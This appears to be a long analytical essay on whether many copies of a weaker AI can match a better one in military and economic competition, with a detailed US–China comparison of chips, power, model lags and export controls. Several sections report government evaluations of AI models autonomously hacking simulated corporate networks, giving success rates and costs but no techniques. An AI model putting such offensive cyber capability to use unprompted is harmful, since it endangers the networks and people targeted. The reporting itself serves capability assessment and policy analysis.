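In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made a weak model outperform stronger ones through *repeated sampling*, which means giving a model many separate attempts at each problem. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at fixing each of 300 faults in real software. It fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250, counting a fault as fixed if any attempt worked. The best system at the time, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43% with one attempt each.

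The weak model could also be cheaper. Five attempts per fault with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the faults for about $11 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

Still, 56% is much less than the formula gives. If every fault had been equally hard and every attempt independent, 250 attempts at 15.9% would have fixed practically all of them. But a model finds some faults easy and others nearly impossible, which the average doesn't show. If a model that succeeds on 10% of tasks has a 10% chance on each, ten attempts would solve 65% of them. If it always solves the same tenth and never the rest, ten attempts would still solve only 10%.

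In many of the experiments, the share of problems solved rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each doubling added about the same amount. If the gains on the software faults had followed this pattern exactly, tripling the attempts would have added about eight percentage points, which is useful but far short of tripling the share solved.

More attempts did not always help. The Pythia models, a family of small models with little training on code, solved none of a set of programming-contest problems even with 10,000 attempts at each. On mathematics problems, one of the smallest Pythia models solved 0.27% with one attempt at each and 57% with 10,000. So whether more attempts helped depended on what the model had learned as well as on its size.

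Newer evidence is less favourable to replacing better AI with more AI. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 models on programming-contest problems that people had graded by difficulty. On the hard problems, models from before September 2024 solved 3.8% with one attempt and 7.0% with ten. Ten attempts would have solved 32% if the problems had been equally hard and the attempts independent. Later models solved 27.6% with one attempt. However, many of them reason at length before they answer, so one attempt can use much more compute than an older model's. Part of the apparent gain in quality therefore comes from using compute on longer attempts instead of more of them.

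Repeated attempts still help small models on tasks they can nearly do. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), the small model GPT-5.4 nano fixed 67% of another set of software faults with one attempt at each. With eight attempts at each, it fixed 79% at least once. The paper uses the term "blind spots" for the remaining failures that no amount of sampling can fix. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so a million copies are much less like a million experts than they might seem.

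### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

Software faults are a convenient test because a program can check each repair automatically. Answers to mathematics problems are harder to check, and Brown and colleagues found that producing a correct answer was much easier than picking it out from the wrong ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems, and with 10,000 attempts it did so for 98.4%. But when the final answer was chosen by the usual methods, such as taking the most common one, the same increase in attempts raised the score by less than one point, to about 41%.

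Selection has improved since then. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had AI models criticise and compare GPT-5.4 nano's eight repairs for each fault, and the chosen repair was correct for 76.4% of the faults. This achieved more than three-quarters of the possible gain from 67% to 79%. With a different model, selection achieved only 24% of the possible gain, or 40% when the judge was given more of the surrounding software.

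Extra copies of a model can also judge answers. If a judge picks the better of two answers 55% of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of 1,001 votes will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But votes from copies of the same model are rarely independent. If the copies share a bias toward the wrong answer, adding votes makes the majority choose that answer more consistently.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, make the strongest military case that more AI can replace better AI in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They expect "scientific strip-mining" wherever success is easy to check. They estimate that a team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars on one promising idea for factoring large numbers, which could break some codes. AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few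 hundred dollars. At 30 cents each, the AI's ideas would be worth buying even if each were three million times less likely to work than the mathematicians' idea. Generous and colleagues infer that strategic advantage may soon depend less on scarce experts than on plentiful compute and energy.

The argument is sound for problems that the model has some chance of solving and for which it keeps producing new ideas. Low prices alone don't guarantee either condition, and the thousandth idea may be a variation on the first. Some of their examples, such as new ways to detect undersea vehicles, are also harder to check than factoring, because a promising method would presumably still need trials at sea.

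### One long attempt or ten short ones

A side with plenty of compute can also let one copy work for longer. McFadyen and four colleagues, mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared the two methods in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They measured compute in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The table gives average results for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. A task counts as solved if any attempt solved it.

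| Tasks | One long attempt | Ten short attempts, same total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (HealthBench) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Computer tasks (TerminalBench) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Separate attempts helped most on questions that a model can answer without tools. They helped little on longer jobs, where an attempt with too few tokens makes no progress. On these jobs, the ten short attempts beat the single long one only when the total budget was close to the largest tested.

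Newer models gained less from the extra attempts. On the mathematics problems, three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt, though there were only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving tasks that older ones could not, and by solving them more reliably. Savings in tokens were less consistent. This counts against the larger power, which could easily substitute more chips for a better model if the better model only did the same work with less computation.

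More compute still improved results. On the mathematics problems, a tenfold increase in the token limit added about 12 percentage points on average. On the software engineering tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. The two oldest models, which most needed the extra compute, stopped improving earlier than the others in mathematics.

Results on research-level proofs were mixed. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tested models on open-ended problems in theoretical computer science. GPT-5.6 Sol, revising each proof over ten rounds of criticism, produced acceptable proofs for 18.8% of the problems. Five such runs raised this to 23.6%, so five times the compute solved about a quarter more problems. Fable 5 without such revision reached 6.8% with one attempt and 14.6% with ten, but the best setting for one attempt was not the best for ten. The setting that was best for ten attempts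 produced shorter answers and solved 58 problems in ten attempts, compared with 45 for the other setting. A power with many copies might therefore choose a model that is slightly worse on average but gives more varied answers.

### Teams of agents

In repeated sampling, the copies work independently, but a team of *agents*, AI models that plan and act over many steps, can divide a job and share results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, always giving a team the same computing budget as a single agent.

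On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. In a planning game where each step depended on the ones before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams had to spend part of their shared budget on messages, and each agent had only partial information about what the others had done. Teams also amplified errors, by the paper's measure 17-fold without any central check and about fourfold when a coordinator checked the agents' work.

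Teams of agents tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, single agents will pass that threshold on more kinds of tasks. The 45% figure is a rough guide, because Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results.

The equal budgets also make the experiment a poor model of the larger power, which could give each agent in a team as much compute as its rival gives a single agent. That would prevent the shortage of tokens but not the confusion. According to *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), several recent studies have found that the gains from adding agents level off or reverse as teams grow. The reasons include duplicated work, too little variety and coordination overhead. More chips directly relieve only the coordination overhead.

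### Hex and handicap chess

Board games have an advantage over most of these tests because they involve an opponent. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The programs used compute in training, to learn which positions are good, and in play, to search through possible moves.

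Training compute could be traded for compute during play at a steady rate. A program with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the compute during play. At that rate, the larger power's threefold advantage during play would offset only about a 2.5-fold advantage in its rival's training compute. A state trains a program once but runs search at every move, so the better-trained program uses less compute overall if it plays often enough.

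A program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of its games. Jones points out that a much simpler game gives the same odds. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with two draws against one holds the highest of the three numbers two times in three. A player with three times its opponent's compute would have a clear advantage but still lose one game in four.

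The exchange also had limits in Hex. A given program improved with more search and then levelled off. Programs needed a minimum amount of training to play better than at random, and this minimum rose fourfold each time the board grew by one row and column, or about 4,000-fold from the 3 × 3 board to the 9 × 9 board. Above the minimum, progress was smooth. Jones warns that other games may behave differently.

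In handicap chess, the stronger player starts without some of its pieces, so the results show how large a material disadvantage greater skill can overcome. In 2016 the chess program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best human players, giving up a pawn, a rook for a knight, or several opening moves. Komodo won one game and drew three. In 2020 David Smerdon, a grandmaster ranked well below Nakamura, beat a later version of Komodo 5–1 when it started each game without a knight.

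Chess players usually count a pawn as one point, a knight as three and a queen as nine, which gives each side 39 points at the start, excluding the king. A program that would have easily beaten either man on equal terms could not make up for the loss of a knight, about 8% of its material. That seems to favour the larger power, but each player in chess moves only one piece at a time and sees the whole board. The side with more material therefore cannot waste it by arriving late or failing to find the enemy, as real armies do.

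The amount of material that skill can replace also depends on the opponent's mistakes. Versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, trained to start without a knight, have since beaten grandmasters in fast games. They look for positions where a human is likely to make a mistake. But any program that started without a knight would almost certainly lose to a perfect opponent. Biddle found something similar in the Gulf War, where Iraqi errors made American technology far more valuable.

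### A simulated company network

Computer attacks are closer to a military task. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from the Institute's hardest simulated company network. Unlike earlier networks, this one had no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) gives the figures for three OpenAI models in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

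| Model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A power with the older of the two Astra models could break into as many such networks as a power with the newer one if its budget were about 2.6 times as large. The larger power could afford this because it has three times the resources. However, each attack would take nearly three times as long, which would matter if the target changed in the meantime.

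GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded, but failures alone can't prove that its chance was zero. If it made 12 attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, a model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would fail all 12 about 7% of the time, and would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 21 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the Institute cautioned that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Even so, going from no successes to success every time in about four months is a much larger change than a gradual fall in cost.

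The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The network had automatic security controls but no staff looking for intruders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the Institute had intended. The models also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The lack of defenders matters most for comparing quantity with quality, because on a defended network, a model that needs many attempts would be more likely to be detected than one that needs few.

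*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier comparison by the AI Security Institute, tested two Chinese models that anyone can download. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and the American model Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. The weaker model is therefore the better purchase for tasks that both can do.

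On an easier simulated network, where a complete attack took 32 steps, a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. But DeepSeek did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, an older American model that was not among the best even when it came out. The Institute averaged ten runs per model, so one of 71 might have got much further. The other Chinese model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

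### Why thresholds appear

A *capability threshold* is a level of quality below which extra copies or attempts add almost nothing. Steady improvement can produce such a threshold when a task has many steps. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the model has the same chance of getting each step right.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Attempts for a 99% chance |
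|---|---|---|
| 99% | 72% | 4 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 132 |
| 80% | 0.08% | about 5,800 |
| 50% | 1 in 4.3 billion | about 20 billion |

A fall in reliability from 90% to 80% multiplies the number of attempts needed by 44. Having three times as many AIs would make up only for a fall from 90% to about 87%. An experimenter who ran each model ten times would probably see the least reliable one fail every time and the most reliable one succeed about seven times, and might conclude that the better model had acquired a new ability.

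The threshold almost disappears if the model can check each step and retry it before moving on. At 50% reliability, 12 attempts per step would give a 99% chance of finishing. That is at most 384 attempts in all, compared with 20 billion if the model can recognise success only at the end. Other thresholds would remain, since a model that lacks a necessary idea will fail at the same step every time.

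### Which military tasks are alike

None of these experiments involved weapons or an armed enemy, so applying them to war is inference. More AI should replace better AI most easily when the enemy can't see failed attempts and successes are easy to check. Examples include searching for a better explosive charge in a reliable simulation and looking for flaws in software that the attacker also owns. A larger power with a year-old model could do well at both if the model is good enough to succeed occasionally.

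Operations against an enemy who reacts are closer to the 32 steps without a second chance. An attacker inside a guarded network, or a force moving up for a surprise attack, cannot go back to the last successful step after a failure, because the enemy may have noticed it. In such operations, a small advantage in reliability could matter more than a threefold advantage in numbers. Inventing a new kind of weapon may also require a minimum level of capability, if the weaker model never produces the necessary idea.

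Directing a drone swarm in battle resembles playing Hex, since each side searches for good moves against an opponent. The larger power could use its extra chips to search further ahead, but only while the drones can reach its data centres. If jamming cuts the link, each drone has only its own small chip and whatever its software learned in training. Better training would then matter more than it did in Hex, where the programs could always use all their allotted computing power during play.

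A threshold would protect the advanced power only until its rival crossed it too. The larger power could cross sooner by putting more of its chips into training, and in Hex the threshold was an amount of training compute. Once both sides had crossed, the trade-off between more AI and better AI might look more like the one between the two Astra models, where the owner of the weaker model needed only about 2.6 times the money.

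## The measured balance between the United States and China

The United States has the best AI models and most of the world's AI chips, while China has more electricity, more factories and far more shipyards. This division differs from that between the two imagined powers because the United States has both the better AI and more chips, the resource AI needs most.

A single score for the balance would not show whether a country's strength lies in its computing power or its models. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes separate measures for a country's total computing power and for the number of frontier models it can field, in the newest generation and in earlier ones. Clancy and Naugle have not yet put figures to these measures, but other researchers have counted chips and tested models.

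### Chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records.

Other counts give China a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is that smuggled chips would add about three percentage points, which explains much of the difference. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that its figures for China were lower bounds because they covered only systems that researchers could verify.

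China's chip production is further behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for the American company Nvidia. The average Nvidia chip is also about 6.6 times as powerful. Measured in *H100-equivalents*, a unit of computing power based on an Nvidia chip from 2022, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

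Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Chinese factories make enough of it for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million processors. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled.

Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, about five times as many as the competing Nvidia system. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, each chip is only a third as powerful as Nvidia's, but the whole system has almost twice the computing power. Total computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the power of each, just as strength is numbers multiplied by quality under Lanchester's linear law, so Huawei can use this approach as long as it has enough chips.

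A chip's arithmetic speed is an imperfect guide to how many AI agents it can run, because agents also need fast memory and connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the latest year measured, total compute grew 2.6-fold, but the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, largely because newer chips are better suited to it. A country that cannot buy the newest chips may therefore fall behind faster in running agents than its share of compute suggests. Huawei's designs are relatively well suited to running agents. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 200 times Huawei's in arithmetic speed and 71 times Huawei's in memory bandwidth.

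### Electricity, factories and ships

China leads on most other resources. In the table, the electricity figures come from the research group Ember, the manufacturing shares from World Bank data, the robot figures from the International Federation of Robotics and the shipbuilding shares from CSIS.

| | United States | China | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022, share of world | 72% | about 10% | 2026 |
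| Electricity generated, terawatt-hours | about 4,400 | about 10,000 | 2024 |
| Growth in electricity demand, terawatt-hours | about 130 | about 620 | 2024 |
| Manufacturing output, share of world | about 17% | about 29% | 2023 |
| Industrial robots installed | 34,000 | 295,000 | 2024 |
| Commercial shipbuilding, share of world | about 0.1% | over 50% | 2023 |

China has far more electricity than its AI chips can use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power. At the end of 2025, China had roughly two million H100-equivalents. Running them all continuously at Horinger's power per H100-equivalent would take about 37 terawatt-hours a year, less than 0.4% of China's electricity.

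The United States may run short of power first. Its largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power in September 2026. It has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity and gets about 2.6 times as much computing from each megawatt. If 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output went to the United States and was as efficient as Colossus 2, running those chips continuously would take nearly 120 terawatt-hours a year, almost as much as the growth in American electricity demand in 2024. A contributor to the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks that American power shortages could help China overtake the United States in compute after 2030. China would also have to learn to make the most advanced chip-printing machines, which Epoch AI does not expect before 2030.

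China builds far more ships than the United States. CSIS calculated that one Chinese state company built more commercial tonnage in 2024 than the American industry had built since the Second World War. Commercial yards can't simply switch to building destroyers, which need weapons, sensors and trained crews, but they have the docks, steelworkers and welders that a long naval war would require. China's navy has more than 370 ships and the American navy about 300, though the American ships are larger on average. Chinese companies also make most of the world's commercial drones and many of the parts in the drones that Russia and Ukraine build.

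War would change the balance of chips as well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in American data centres. Taiwan is also where a war between the two countries is most likely to start. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply. If new production stopped for both, the United States would still have about seven times as many chips as China, as long as those chips survived attack. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to move, and Clancy and Naugle note that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones. The side with more factories would then be better placed to attack the other's compute and to rebuild its own power stations.

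### How far behind Chinese models are

In April 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI treats AI models like students sitting an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

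1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ))

CAISI estimated these values from 35 models' results on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek's lag is the time since American models first reached the same ability. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has about ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so on a task that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

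| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The first three tests are public and fairly easy for current models, so they can show only a small gap. The puzzles and PortBench are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train for them. On the tests DeepSeek selected, its model looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI is part of one of the competing governments, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, which DeepSeek may not have done.

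This also helps explain why some reports describe near parity. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gave Stanford's estimate of the gap as 2.7%, and in October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Percentages like these are hard to interpret. For example, DeepSeek scored only six points below GPT-5.5 on the science questions but gave two and a half times as many wrong answers.

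The pattern recurred in July with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It beat the leading American models at designing web pages and other visible parts of software, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The British and American testing institutes then tested it on cyberattacks. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models. In a separate test, the best American models gained full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. The cyberattack results matter more for a military comparison than the software design results.

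Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, which is about the same as CAISI's estimate despite covering a longer period. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open Chinese models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

Some of the disagreement comes from how analysts convert scores into months. Suppose the leader's best model scores 150 in January and 158 in July, and the follower reaches 154 in October. The follower is nine months behind if compared with the leader's January model, which it has passed, and three months behind if compared with the July model, which it has not matched. A line drawn through the leader's scores reaches 154 in April, which puts the follower six months behind. scaling01 prefers the line in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up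 to the US Frontier?* because the other two methods are biased in opposite directions, although a line can hide a sudden change of pace.

The estimated lead depends on whether it is measured in time or in index points. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best models anyone can download, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by four months, or eight index points. It also finds that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points is about seven months of progress.

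All these estimates compare released models. *Are Chinese AI models actually catching up?* argues that American laboratories keep their best models to themselves for months, partly for safety testing, so new Chinese models are compared with American models that are already old. If American companies wait three months longer than Chinese ones before release, a measured lag of seven months means an actual lag of ten. Nobody outside the companies knows the true difference, and a government at war would want the unreleased models.

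### What a lead is worth in compute

Developers can buy quality with quantity by training on more compute. *Scaling laws* describe how much they get for it. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and measured each one's *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If a developer divides its compute sensibly between a larger model and more training text, their results imply roughly

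loss = E + k / C^0.15

where C is the training compute, k is a constant and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Tripling the compute cuts the removable part by about 15%, and multiplying it by ten cuts it by about 30%. The returns diminish but don't stop.

A lead in methods can also be measured in chips. If improved methods double effective compute every d months, a lead of m months is equivalent to having 2^(m/d) times as much compute. With a doubling every six months, a nine-month lead is equivalent to 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as much compute, which a rival with three times as many chips could just offset.

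| Methods double effective compute every | Value of a nine-month lead | Value of a one-year lead | Longest lead that triple compute offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8× | 16× | 5 months |
| 6 months | 2.8× | 4× | 9.5 months |
| 12 months | 1.7× | 2× | 19 months |

In the imagined war, threefold compute would thus offset a one-year lead in methods only at the slowest of these rates.

The calculation assumes that the nine-month lag is entirely in methods, but the published estimates measure a lag in models, and the leader's models improve partly because it keeps adding chips. If the leader's training compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's total did recently, nine months of progress combine a 2.8-fold gain from methods with a roughly twofold gain from hardware. A rival that kept its present methods would have to increase its training compute nearly sixfold to catch up.

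The calculation's most important assumption is that the rival turns extra compute into capability at the same rate as the leader. The rival might gain less if its chips sit idle more often or are spread among many companies. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, much of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories, so a country's total is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run.

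The value of a method can also depend on scale. An earlier estimate put the efficiency gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) switched off individual improvements in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements in the literature added less than another factor of ten. Most of the rest came from methods whose benefit grows with compute, chiefly the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer used in today's language models. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to large models, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

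Suppose a new method only matches the old one at some small scale, but its advantage grows as the square root of compute. At 100 times that scale, the method is worth a tenfold increase in compute, and at 10,000 times, a hundredfold increase. A country with a seventh of its rival's compute would get an advantage about 2.7 times smaller from the same method. A compute-rich power that lacked the method would need more and more extra compute to offset its rival's lead as both scaled up, but if it copied the method, it would benefit more than the inventor. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence mostly concerns one design change, and later improvements may not follow the pattern.

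The United States has both more compute and better models, so China has no threefold advantage to offset the American lead. The American advantage in compute could explain China's whole lag. If methods improve fourfold a year and training compute grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. A country with equally good methods but a seventh of the compute would be ten months behind, which is more than most estimates of the Chinese lag. This estimate assumes that each country's best training run is proportional to its total compute, and it ignores imitation. Still, it gives little reason to think that Chinese researchers are much worse at their work. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) credits China with a deep supply of AI engineers, and CAISI found DeepSeek's model cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven tests.

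### Whether export controls work

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. If compute explains most of the gap between American and Chinese models, these controls could account for a large part of the American lead.

Smuggled chips have certainly reached China despite export controls. Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that left legal channels, and allowing for undetected cases raises the median estimate to about 530,000. Counting the dealers in China's grey market and their typical sales gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies can also rent chips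 in other countries, which the export controls generally allow.

China is still short of compute. It has about a tenth of the world's AI compute even with smuggled chips, and its own chips are hard to use. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI attributes the difficulty to unstable and badly documented software, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for several years.

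Sceptics can point out that Chinese models kept improving under the controls, and the AI Security Institute estimates that the lag of open Chinese models shrank in that time. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese developers turning to models that need less compute, and Chinese chips beginning to run popular models and train new ones. The controls may thus have given Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. China also caused part of its chip shortage itself by restricting imports of a weaker Nvidia chip after the United States allowed sales of it to resume in July 2025.

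The timing of the shortage, however, weakens the sceptics' case. Before the memory controls took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign memory, enough for one to two million chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. A control that takes two years to cause a shortage would not have held back the models of 2025. In November 2026 Tencent announced that its next AI model would be late, and Alibaba announced that its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports an analyst's view that the controls are responsible. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published the same month, raised the possibility of a nine-month gap. Announcements from two companies are weak evidence, but they came when the shortage should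 have begun to affect Chinese firms.

The controls' future effect depends on how strict Washington keeps them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the sale would more than double the roughly two million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025.

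### Copying, stealing and giving away models

A follower with too few chips can save compute through *distillation*, which means putting a large number of questions to the leader's models and training its own model on the answers. The leader has already done the work of finding out what a good answer looks like. Distillation can keep a follower close behind, but it works only on models the follower can reach, so an American company can slow it by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping its best model private. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories, along with export controls and immature Chinese chips.

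If China stole the weights of the leading American model, it would close the gap in quality at once, gaining even abilities that no list of questions would have drawn out. It would still have only about a seventh of America's compute to run copies on, and it would start to fall behind again with the next American model unless it stole that one too. For a war lasting a few months, one well-timed theft might be enough.

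Chinese companies have been giving their own models away. DeepSeek published V4 Pro's weights, and Moonshot planned to do the same with Kimi K3 within two weeks of its release. This wins them users around the world, but it also lets the United States run the same models on several times as many chips as China has. CAISI tested DeepSeek's model on Nvidia chips, including some from the B200 generation, which smugglers were bringing into China.

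## Models of whether a small lead grows

A steady lead, such as the seven months or so that American AI models have kept over Chinese ones, becomes more valuable if growth speeds up as economies or technologies advance. Recent models of this process differ mainly in how quickly a follower could copy the leader and whether the leader would run short of chips.

### Growth that preserves a ratio and growth that widens it

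When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. If the leader's economy is twice the size of the follower's and both grow by 3% a year, both will have doubled after about 23 years, and the leader's will still be twice as large.

Now suppose that the growth rate rises in proportion to size, so that an economy of size 1 grows by 2% a year and an economy of size 2 by 4%. After t years, an economy that started at size Y₀ has reached

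Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k is 0.02 in this example.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 24 | 50 | 1.9 | 26 |

The leader's economy becomes infinite in year 25 under this formula, so the formula can hold only until energy, materials or something else runs out. The follower stays exactly 25 years behind, reaching size 2 in year 25 and size 3.3 in year 35. The ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's increases because growth accelerates, so 25 years of growth multiplies an economy by more and more.

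Better technology can also let a smaller power overtake a larger one in output. Suppose the larger power has three times the advanced power's output and grows by 10% a year, while better AI lets the advanced power grow by 50%. The advanced power overtakes it in about three and a half years. But if the larger power copies the AI after one year, its output is still 2.2 times as large, and the ratio stays there because both then grow at the same rate. To overtake within a one-year lead, the advanced power would have to more than triple its output in that year.

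### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. His main argument uses the equation above. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially any work people can. A country with AGI, and robots for the physical work, could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger, and the biggest economy would end up producing nearly all of the world's output. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

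Trade affects which economy is the biggest. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would be three times as large and would outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. The United States and its allies already have that much between them. Davidson thinks the United States might get there alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (Eight times 25% is 200%, so the factor has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which gives 73%.)

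A country that left the world economy would lose a lot of output, since no country can make advanced chips entirely by itself. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and could threaten to leave to get better terms. It would lose less output if it separated gradually. If economies were doubling every year or faster, even a large loss would not last long.

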